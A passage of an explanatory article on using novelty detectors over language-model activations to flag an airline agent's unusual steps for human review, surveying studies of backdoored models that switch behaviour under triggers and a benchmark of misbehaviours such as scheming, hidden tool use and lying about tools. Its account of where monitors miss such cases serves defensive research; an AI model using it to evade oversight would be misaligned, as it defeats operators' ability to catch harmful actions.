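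Sun and colleagues also divide each activation by its length. Without this step, the detector accepted 61 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images. In their classifier, familiar images had longer activations, which put them far from one another and made them look isolated. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, include this cosine version among the detectors they run on the activations of robot-control models.

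The nearest-neighbour detector doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, so it can work with fewer samples than dimensions. However, it has to store the reference activations and search them for each new one. A million activations with 4,096 entries take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Comparing a new activation with all of them takes about 4 billion multiplications, half as many as an 8-billion-parameter model needs for a token. Search libraries can avoid most of these comparisons. Even with every ImageNet image in the reference set, Sun and colleagues' detector took 10 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the classifier, while Mahalanobis distance took 36. For an agent with a few hundred reference steps, the storage and search time would be negligible.

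Because the detector doesn't adjust for how much each entry normally varies, an irrelevant entry that varies a lot can dominate the distance. Consecutive steps of an agent's run share most of their conversation, so their activations are probably similar. A new activation's ten nearest neighbours could therefore all come from one unusual run. Counting at most one neighbour per run would prevent this.

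### Correcting for uneven density

Suppose the airline's refunds follow a script, so their activations lie about 0.1 apart, while rebookings vary more and lie about 1 apart. A new activation 0.5 from the nearest refunds is very unusual for a refund, but a nearest-neighbour detector scores it lower than an ordinary rebooking that is 1 from its neighbours.

The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing an activation's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. A value near 1 means the activation is about as isolated as its neighbours. The odd refund gets roughly 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the ordinary rebooking gets 1/1 = 1.

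The exact calculation first defines the reach from an activation h to a neighbour o as the larger of two numbers, the distance between them and o's distance to its own k-th neighbour. This prevents near-identical activations from producing distances close to zero. The local density of h is 1 divided by its average reach to its k neighbours, and the LOF is

LOF(h) = average local density of h's neighbours ÷ local density of h

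The detector stores the reference activations along with the local density and k-th-neighbour distance of each, so it needs little more computation than the plain version. But the correction can go too far. If refund activations are almost identical, a harmless change of wording can put a new one many times farther away than usual. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Sun and colleagues' LOF detector accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, while the plain k-th-neighbour distance accepted 11%.

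### Gaussian mixtures

A density detector estimates the density of normal activations around a new activation and gives a high novelty score where that density is low. Nearest-neighbour distance also gives a rough estimate of density. If the k-th nearest of n reference activations is at distance r from the new activation, the density there is about k/n divided by the volume of a ball with radius r, so a larger r means a lower density.

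A Gaussian mixture describes the density as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, called components:

p(h) = w₁N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂N(h; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

N(h; μ, Σ) is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each reference activation is to belong to each component and using these probabilities to update the components' weights, means and covariances. It can therefore find the refunds and the rebookings without anyone labelling them. The novelty score is −log p(h), which rises as the density p(h) falls.

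The airline's reference activations can be modelled by a mixture of two equally weighted components, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The density is 0.059 at every reference activation, 0.0029 at Q and 0.00004 at P. P is about 74 times less likely than Q, and both are much less likely than any reference activation.

| Detector | P | Q | Highest score of a reference activation |
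| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, one mean | 0 | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per task | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 18 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Two-component mixture | 10.1 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

With a single mean, the airline's detector would send the cello request to a reviewer but let the ambiguous request through, scoring it as more normal than anything the agent had processed before. Missing the ambiguous request is the more worrying mistake, because an agent that can't tell which of two tasks to do might cancel a ticket the passenger still needs. With one nearest neighbour, the detector would send only the ambiguous request to a reviewer. An operator whose agent has several normal kinds of task should avoid a single mean unless it keeps a separate detector for each task.

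Mixtures are harder to use on real activations. Each component has its own covariance matrix to estimate, so every added component worsens the shortage of samples. A component can also centre on a single reference activation, and then its variance shrinks to zero and its density grows without limit. Müller and Hein report that attempts to apply mixtures to already-trained ImageNet-scale classifiers have so far failed.

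Ganguly and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the mixture to twelve numbers per text instead of to the embeddings themselves. These numbers, four from each of three embedding models, measure how the text is positioned relative to its neighbours and the reference texts. The researchers choose the number of mixture components using a criterion that penalises complexity.

### Normalising flows

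A normalising flow can learn much more complicated shapes. It is a neural network f that turns each activation h into another vector z of the same size and can be run backwards to recover h. Training adjusts f so that the reference activations, once transformed, look like samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of a new activation is then

log p(h) = log p_z(f(h)) + log |det ∂f/∂h|

The first term is the log density of the transformed activation under the standard Gaussian. The second corrects for how f stretches space. If f doubles a region's volume, the same probability occupied half the space before the transformation, so the original density is twice the transformed density and the correction adds log 2.

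Many flows use coupling layers to keep the network reversible. A coupling layer splits the vector in half and copies one half unchanged. It feeds that half into a small network, which computes how much to scale and shift each entry of the other half. Because the copied half is still available, the layer can recompute the same scales and shifts and undo them. The stretching term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Further layers swap or mix the entries so that every part of the vector gets transformed.

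The detector stores only the flow's weights, and scoring takes one pass through the flow. But the flow has to be trained first, and with only a few hundred reference activations it can memorise them and give new normal ones a low density. A flow also has trouble with separate groups, because it stretches and bends one continuous Gaussian and can't split it. Some density therefore always remains between the refunds and the rebookings, where P may lie.

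### Why a density can rank unfamiliar inputs as more likely

Flows can assign a higher density to unfamiliar data than to normal data, which is their worst known problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits and house numbers only 2.39. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and the flow gives a typical house-number photograph a density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times higher.

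The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the house numbers a higher density throughout training, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. A flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 0.064 for the same type of flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, which means that it ranked the two images the wrong way round in about 94% of pairs with one image from each dataset.

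Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. House-number photographs have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the training data. For flows whose stretching term is the same for every input, they derive an approximation that gives the less varied images higher density, whatever the flow's weights. They also confirm that making images greyer raises their density.

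The same thing happens with an ordinary Gaussian in many dimensions. If an activation has 4,096 independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its log density is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. A typical activation has a squared distance of about 4,096. One with entries half as large as usual has a squared distance of about 1,024, so its log density is higher by about 1,536. Density is highest at the centre, but samples practically never land near it because there is so little space there. Doubling the radius of a ball in 4,096 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2 to the power of 4,096.

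Samples therefore concentrate in a thin shell around the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in 10,000 safe text embeddings, whose distances from their mean closely followed the distribution expected for a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian.

This suggests that a detector should also flag activations whose density is too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an input's density is close to the values typical of normal data. This test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain density had failed. The same idea works for Mahalanobis distance. In the airline example, the lowest squared distance of any reference activation is 0.4, so a detector with both a lower and an upper limit would flag P, at 0, and Q, at 8.9.

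Researchers disagree about what causes the paradox, which determines whether a lower limit is enough. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a rival account that blames errors in the estimated density instead of the shell, so the remedy would be a better density model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most photographs, instead of what the pictures show. Changing the coupling layers improved detection. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that a flow can assign a high density to simple images but almost no total probability to the region around them. This would explain why the paradox arises only when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

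Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density-based detection has a deeper problem, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose 90% of normal activations fall in one interval of length 1 and 10% in another of the same length, so the densities are 0.9 and 0.1. Stretching the first interval to ten times its length loses no information, but its density drops to 0.09, and the common activations now look less likely than the rare ones. Even a perfect density model would rank the activations differently after the stretch. Choosing which layer of an agent to monitor also determines the coordinates, and nothing guarantees that density at that layer will track what a reviewer cares about.

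All of this evidence about the paradox comes from images, whereas a monitor works with activations. Kim and colleagues tested flows on 47 tabular datasets and ten datasets of image and text embeddings, and found the paradox to be rare outside raw pixels. On the CIFAR-10 embeddings, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.95. They attribute the difference between tabular data and images to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations.

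This is only partly reassuring for agents. Most of the tabular collections had fewer than 100 features, while one activation of Llama-3.1-8B has more entries than a CIFAR-10 photograph has pixel values. The embedding results are more relevant, but Kim and colleagues count a case as paradoxical only if the flow does clearly worse than most other detectors. On embeddings of film reviews, the flow's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, but this didn't count as paradoxical because the other detectors were nearly as bad. A flow's extra flexibility may also help little on activations. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in their CIFAR-100 test with flows, the AUROC rose only from 0.75 to 0.76.

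### Deep SVDD

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a network φ to map reference activations close to a fixed point c, by minimising the average of ‖φ(h) − c‖². The novelty score of a new activation is its own squared distance, ‖φ(h) − c‖². The detector learns a boundary rather than a density, because an activation counts as normal if φ maps it inside a sphere around c. It stores the network and c, and scoring takes one pass through the network. Hofmann and colleagues used it on language-model activations as one of the baselines for their own method.

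The network can make the training distances small by discarding information. In the extreme case, it maps every activation to c, so nothing looks novel. Designers prevent this by restricting the network, for example by removing the constant terms that would let it ignore its input. But the network can still discard some of the information needed to recognize novel activations.

Suppose c = 0 and the network can learn one of two mappings in the airline example. The first maps (x, y) to (|x| − 3, y), which places the refunds on top of the rebookings. The squared distance from c is then 1 for every reference activation, 4 for Q and 9 for P, so the detector catches both Q and P. The second mapping keeps only y. It lowers the average squared distance of the reference activations to 0.5, so training selects it. Q still scores 4, but P scores 0, so the detector misses P.

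No scoring method can recover a distinction that the activations don't contain. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, because the classifier's training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats. They also trained a linear detector on activations from larger classifiers, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Novelty detectors are not given labelled unfamiliar examples, yet even with them the linear detector could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder collections.

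## How the detectors compare on the same language models

In the airline example, the choice of formula determined whether an ambiguous request or a cello booking went to a reviewer. On real language models, that choice has often mattered less than the model and the task. Much of the evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, who ran a wide range of detectors on their models that answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob.

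### A test for a switch in behaviour

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of about a dozen question sets, on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations, science and the sentiment of texts. The reference set for each detector contained only easy questions asked under four Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions asked under twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. In the population task, questions about smaller populations count as harder, so a detector fitted on questions about large cities was tested on questions about small towns.

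Hard Alice questions are therefore unfamiliar too. To do well, a detector has to score the Bob cases as even more unusual.

The AUROC in this test measures how well a detector spots a switch in behaviour, not how well it spots mistakes. Flagging one of Bob's correct answers counts as a success. If the model gets a hard question wrong under an Alice-like name, the case still counts as normal, and flagging it lowers the AUROC. The models also answer one question at a time, with no tools or later steps. A high AUROC here is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice an agent failing to rebook a passenger.

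### Results on Mistral and Llama

These are the average AUROCs for detectors that saw no test data:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of a flow | – | 0.737 |
| The flow's own density | – | 0.581 |

The local outlier factor (LOF) scores highest on both models, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance is not robust. An earlier research update from EleutherAI, the group behind the study, gives the same 0.846 for LOF on Mistral but 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance, which puts Mahalanobis distance ahead. The Llama averages include three tasks on which the model never properly learned to switch behaviour, so there was little to detect. Without those tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and LOF 0.843.

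The flow's 0.581 is also a poor guide to how well flows can work. EleutherAI trained the flow on activations from the original Llama, not on the trusted cases, and suspects that the fine-tuning or the style of the questions had moved activations away from what the flow had learned. On addition, the flow's density did no better than chance, at 0.489, while Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs, with the mean and covariance refitted to trusted cases, reached 0.999. Refitting fixed the problem, but the result was no better than Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

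The differences between tasks were much larger than those between detectors. Here are the AUROCs averaged over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to switch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
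| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

By accident, over 99% of the correct answers to the science questions were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so every test case differed from the reference in a way unrelated to Bob. The population task had a similar flaw, but detectors still did well on it with Mistral.

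Llama's worrying results are on population and sentiment, where the model did change its behaviour but the detectors mostly missed it. Llama switched less decisively than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks, which explains part of the gap. EleutherAI found a better explanation in the activations. It divided the squared distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations by the total variance. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's.

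An operator can't calculate this ratio in advance, because it requires examples of the abnormal behaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's outputs as a substitute that doesn't need such examples, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio. The team called its Llama results discouraging and concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. It then gave the work lower priority.

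### Why an earlier average of 0.95 fell

EleutherAI's first experiments had produced much better results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer, using only easy Alice questions. It then measured Mahalanobis distance on the probes' outputs instead of on the activations. The average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned to switch strongly.

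But those prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well just by detecting which name appeared. The team expected the probes to mostly avoid this problem, since a good predictor of the answer should ignore the name. Performance still dropped significantly when the team varied the names, so the detector had partly relied on them.

Varying the names may not have completely removed the problem. To switch, the model still has to represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector may respond to that instead of to the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral failed to learn the switch on modular addition, yet LOF separated Alice cases from Bob cases on that task with an AUROC of 0.999. Since the model's answers barely changed, the detector was probably responding to something other than the faulty rule, such as the kind of name.

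Detectors can also do much worse when the prompt contains no obvious cue. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to give a hostile reply under certain conditions. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 when the condition was a fixed tag in the prompt, but only 0.554 when it was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The model switched to hostile replies just as reliably in both cases. The best of the four activation-based detectors they tried reached 0.761 on the biographies, while their own method, which doesn't compare activations, reached 0.982.

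An agent's failures will rarely come with a fixed tag. For example, a customer-service agent that mishandles refunds for one type of fare has to infer the type from the booking. The biography result is therefore the better guide to how these detectors would perform on agents, though it comes from a single small model.

### Detectors that fail on the same tasks

Adding a second detector may not make up for the first one's weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF for every combination of task and layer, and found a correlation of 0.97. The two detectors worked on the same combinations, and when one was near chance, the other usually was too.

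Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, although the two methods have almost nothing in common except the activations they start from. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The detector counts the features that are active in a new case but were never active in the trusted cases.

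Given these correlations, adding LOF to a Mahalanobis monitor is unlikely to help on a task where Mahalanobis distance is at chance, and it would add false alarms whenever LOF flagged a good run that the Mahalanobis detector had passed. The correlations don't show that the detectors flag the same individual cases, since two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a task and miss different Bob cases.

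The same pattern appears in video surveillance. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) compared nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors on features from image models. Both had an AUROC of about 0.70 when the normal and test footage came from the same collection, and about 0.50 when the footage came from different collections.

Detectors are less alike when they use different kinds of information. Johnston and colleagues also scored cases by attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affected the answer. The correlation between an attribution detector and Mahalanobis distance was only 0.60. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied another, LOF had an AUROC of 0.957 on attributions and 0.513 on activations.

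Simple ways of combining activations and attributions didn't help. In EleutherAI's first update, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral averaged 0.871 with activations alone and 0.805 with attributions alone. Averaging the two scores gave 0.843, and joining the activations and attributions before computing a distance gave 0.850. An operator would do better to use whichever detector works on each task, but finding that out requires labelled failures.

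Unlabelled test data helped more than a second detector did. The team's "quantum entropy" detector rescales the new cases so that trusted data would have the same variance in every direction. If the new cases vary much more than trusted data would in some direction, a group of them probably differs from the trusted cases, so the detector gives that direction extra weight. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On the sentiment task with Mistral, it reached 0.975, compared with 0.658 for LOF.

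An operator could use this method to re-rank last week's runs, though it would probably work less well than in the experiment. Bob cases were common in the test data and all followed the same rule, so they shifted the activations in a consistent direction. EleutherAI points out that the advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of abnormal behaviour than examples of it. A few failures with unrelated causes would add little variance in any one direction.

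### Newer models and harmful text

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on six chat models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma 4 26B. Each detector was fitted to about 206,000 harmless examples and tested on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The results show how well the detectors flag harmful text, but not how well they flag a switch between two ways of answering or failure at a task.

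The averages below cover the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The recall figures use a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.858 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 6% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster | 0.904 | 47% |
| Reconstruction error within a cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
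| Probe trained on harmful examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the normal data. Chen and colleagues designed the two cluster methods, which use a sparse autoencoder's features and sort the harmless examples into groups. One measures how far a new case lies from the centre of its nearest group, counting only the features most often active in harmless text. The other measures how badly a network adapted to that group reconstructs the new case's activation.

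Mahalanobis distance and the mixture differ by only 0.01 in AUROC but by 13 percentage points in recall. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all good runs, while an operator cares only about thresholds that flag few enough runs for reviewers to handle. The best detector also varied by model. On GPT-oss-20B, the mixture caught 73% of harmful cases and Mahalanobis distance caught 42%, but on Llama 3 8B, Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more, 41% compared with 38%.

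The Gaussian mixture succeeded here, unlike the attempts on image classifiers that Müller and Hein describe. But Chen and colleagues had 206,000 examples, far more data for estimating each component than an operator with a few hundred trusted runs would have. Such an operator can't count on the mixture having the same advantage over a single Gaussian.

All these figures depend on the harmless test cases resembling the reference set. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the reference set lacked, the AUROC of their cluster-distance method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. At 0.27, a harmless case scores higher than a harmful one in nearly three out of four pairs. They restored the AUROC to at least 0.96 by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labelled samples of 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. But an operator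 with labelled failures could also train a probe, which had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 in the same test.

### Seven kinds of misbehaviour

Feng and colleagues come closer to an agent's work, because some of their test conversations involve tools. Their benchmark, called MOOD, covers seven kinds of misbehaviour that they kept out of the monitors' training data. They tested a safety classifier alone and with a novelty detector added to it. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on familiar conversations, monitors built on Gemma 2 9B had the following recall:

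| Misbehaviour | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
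| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Feng and colleagues found that adding Mahalanobis distance to a classifier gave higher average recall than adding perplexity on five of the six models they tried. These results are for the classifier and detector together, so they don't show how well Mahalanobis distance would do alone.

Novelty detection also improved the monitor with little extra compute. Adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average recall from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a classifier about 20 times larger.

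Recall was lowest on the tool and code conversations, which are closest to an agent's work. Mahalanobis distance roughly tripled recall for hidden tool use, where the assistant conceals an action such as sending a user's data to a third party, but the monitor still missed more than nine in ten of these cases.

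## When an unfamiliar state signals a likely mistake and when it does not

Sending unfamiliar states to a person prevents mistakes only if the mistakes happen in those states. The strongest case for the method is a mathematical proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They consider an agent that starts with no experience and can ask a mentor what to do. Some mistakes are catastrophes, meaning that the agent can't later repair the harm. Under certain assumptions, the agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, and the number of times it asks for help grows more slowly than the number of steps, so over a long run it asks on a smaller and smaller share of steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have a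 job to do and whose actions change the situations they face later.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

At each step, the later version of the algorithm does the following:

1. A learner trained on the mentor's past answers proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states in which it has already asked for help, and finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action.
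3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random from time to time, even in familiar states, so that the learner keeps improving.

This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, except that it compares the current state only with states that led to the same action. Suppose the airline's agent proposes a refund for a request that closely resembles dozens of past requests that led to rebookings, but none that led to a refund. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector would match the request to the rebookings and allow the refund, whereas this algorithm would send it for review. An airline could do the same by keeping a separate reference set for each tool the agent can call. The monitor would then have to score each step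 after the agent wrote its tool call but before the call ran.

The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that an action the mentor considers right in one state is probably almost as safe in a similar state:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here s is the current state, s′ is an earlier one, π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did in s′. The constant L limits how fast that difference can grow with the distance between the two states. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying the earlier action adds at most two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

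Asking in unfamiliar states therefore limits the risk added by each mistake to Lε, and the learner limits the number of mistakes. The total added risk is at most the product of these two limits.

Local generalisation is not enough without a good learner. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections, where the right action in one gives no clue to the right action in the next. An agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps must guess in most sections, and in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples.

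### What happens in 4,096 dimensions

For T steps and states with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set the threshold at ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of requests for help then grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Requests for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 501,000 |
| 64 | 0.81 | 899,000 |
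| 4,096 | 0.997 | 998,000 |

The agent asks for help on one step in ten when the state has two dimensions, but on 99.8% of steps when the state is a Llama-3.1-8B activation with 4,096 entries. It would need about 10^8,194 steps to bring that rate down to one in ten. The limit on the added risk falls just as slowly.

The number of queries needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because an agent has to ask at least once in each region before that region becomes familiar. A square with sides of length 1 contains 10,000 cells that are 0.01 wide, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of the same length contains 10^20.

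The limit on requests includes constants that weaken it further. One is the diameter of the set of states the agent visits, raised to the power n, the number of dimensions. If the diameter is 2, this multiplies the limit by 4 in two dimensions and by 2^4,096 in 4,096 dimensions. In the second case, the limit is far larger than the number of steps, so it doesn't rule out a request at every step.

Raw activations would also be much too far apart for such a threshold. If each of the 4,096 entries is independent and has a variance of 1, two normal activations are typically about 90 apart. At a threshold of 0.997, every activation would count as unfamiliar and the agent would ask on every step. An operator can make the monitor usable by raising the threshold to the distances found in trusted runs, but this gives up the guarantee. At a distance of 90, local generalisation limits the added risk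 to 90L, which is below 1, and so tells us something about a probability, only if L is below about 0.011. Nobody has measured L for an agent's activations.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also note that the algorithm must measure distances perfectly, which is like requiring a perfect OOD detector. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of requests, and a monitor's reference set is data of this kind. Activations may also occupy far fewer than 4,096 dimensions in practice. But even with 64 dimensions, the size to which TrajGuard compresses activations, the agent in the table asks for help on nine steps in ten.

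The result is therefore best read as support for asking when a state is unfamiliar, provided that distance tracks risk. The state can be any encoding of the agent's situation, and a poor encoding can break that assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, an encoding that records only size will place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot too close together. An airline with a 24-hour cancellation rule has the same problem with requests made 23 and 25 hours after booking. Only one passenger is owed a full refund, but the two conversations are almost identical, so the model's activations for them may be close together.

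An agent can also decide when to ask for help without measuring distance. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that weighs many hypotheses about how the world works. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that the event will lead to the worst possible reward from then on, so its expected reward drops. If the expected reward drops far enough, a mentor takes over. This method doesn't require choosing an encoding, but the agent has to update its beliefs about every possible environment. Plaut and colleagues chose to measure distance partly because such calculations become intractable in complex environments.

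If no mentor is available, the agent could do nothing when a state is too unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves that this can also work, but its bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions. If every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee good results. The paper also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which isn't true when a passenger's connection leaves in an hour.

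### Familiar mistakes and unfamiliar successes

In the proof, a state counts as familiar only if the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a nearby state. A monitor's reference set is weaker evidence because it shows only that the agent was in similar states during successful runs. The agent can still make a mistake in a state that resembles the reference set or do well in one that doesn't.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the question of whether an input resembles the training data from the question of whether the model handles it correctly. This gives four combinations, shown here with invented cases from the airline:

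| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | A passenger asks for the next flight to Boston, and the agent books it | A passenger cancels a day-old booking, and the agent counts the 24 hours in the wrong time zone |
| Unfamiliar | A passenger asks to bring a beehive, and the agent finds the rule and applies it | A volcanic eruption closes airports in three countries, and the agent rebooks a passenger through one of them |

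A perfect novelty detector would flag the beehive and the eruption. The beehive alert would waste a reviewer's time, and the time-zone mistake would go unreviewed.

Guérin and colleagues measured how well unfamiliarity predicts mistakes in image classifiers. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new subjects, some contained familiar images made brighter, blurrier or coarser, and some contained images altered to fool the classifier. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

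When the unfamiliar images showed new subjects, this perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it missed more on the other two kinds. Every alert about a new subject was correct, because the classifier had no right answer available. On the other kinds, many alerts were for images the classifier had labelled correctly. For example, one classifier correctly labelled about 94% of ordinary photographs and about 80% after the researchers doubled the brightness. If a detector flagged all the brightened photographs, about four in five of its alerts would be false alarms.

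The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 6% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If half of the images are unfamiliar, the detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it catches 14%, because most of the errors are on familiar images. An airline's agent is probably closer to the second case, since most passengers want the same few things.

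Unlike a classifier, an agent also has no fixed list of answers, so it can correctly handle a kind of request it has never seen before. As a model gets better at handling new situations, more of its unfamiliar states will lead to good outcomes, and the precision of novelty alerts will fall. Improving the model could therefore make this kind of monitor less useful, unless mistakes in familiar states fall even faster.

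Whether an unfamiliar state signals a likely mistake also depends on how agents fail. Naagarajan and Streif say distance was useful on their customer-service runs because the agents mostly failed by stopping too early rather than by taking a harmful action.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best at detecting errors. For example, a monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such clear lead in detecting unfamiliar images. An operator choosing between detectors should therefore test how well they detect errors.

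The same paper supports building the reference set from trusted runs only. When the researchers removed the training images the classifier had got wrong, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. One network had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, so a few bad examples can matter. But a detector based on a mean would be less sensitive to them than Outside-the-Box, whose box encloses all the reference activations and can be stretched by a single outlier.

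### When the useful signal is missing or buried

Some unfamiliar inputs produce activations that look normal. Li and colleagues describe two causes in image classifiers. The activations may lack the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as in a classifier that could barely separate dogs from cats, or they may contain those features among many irrelevant ones that obscure them.

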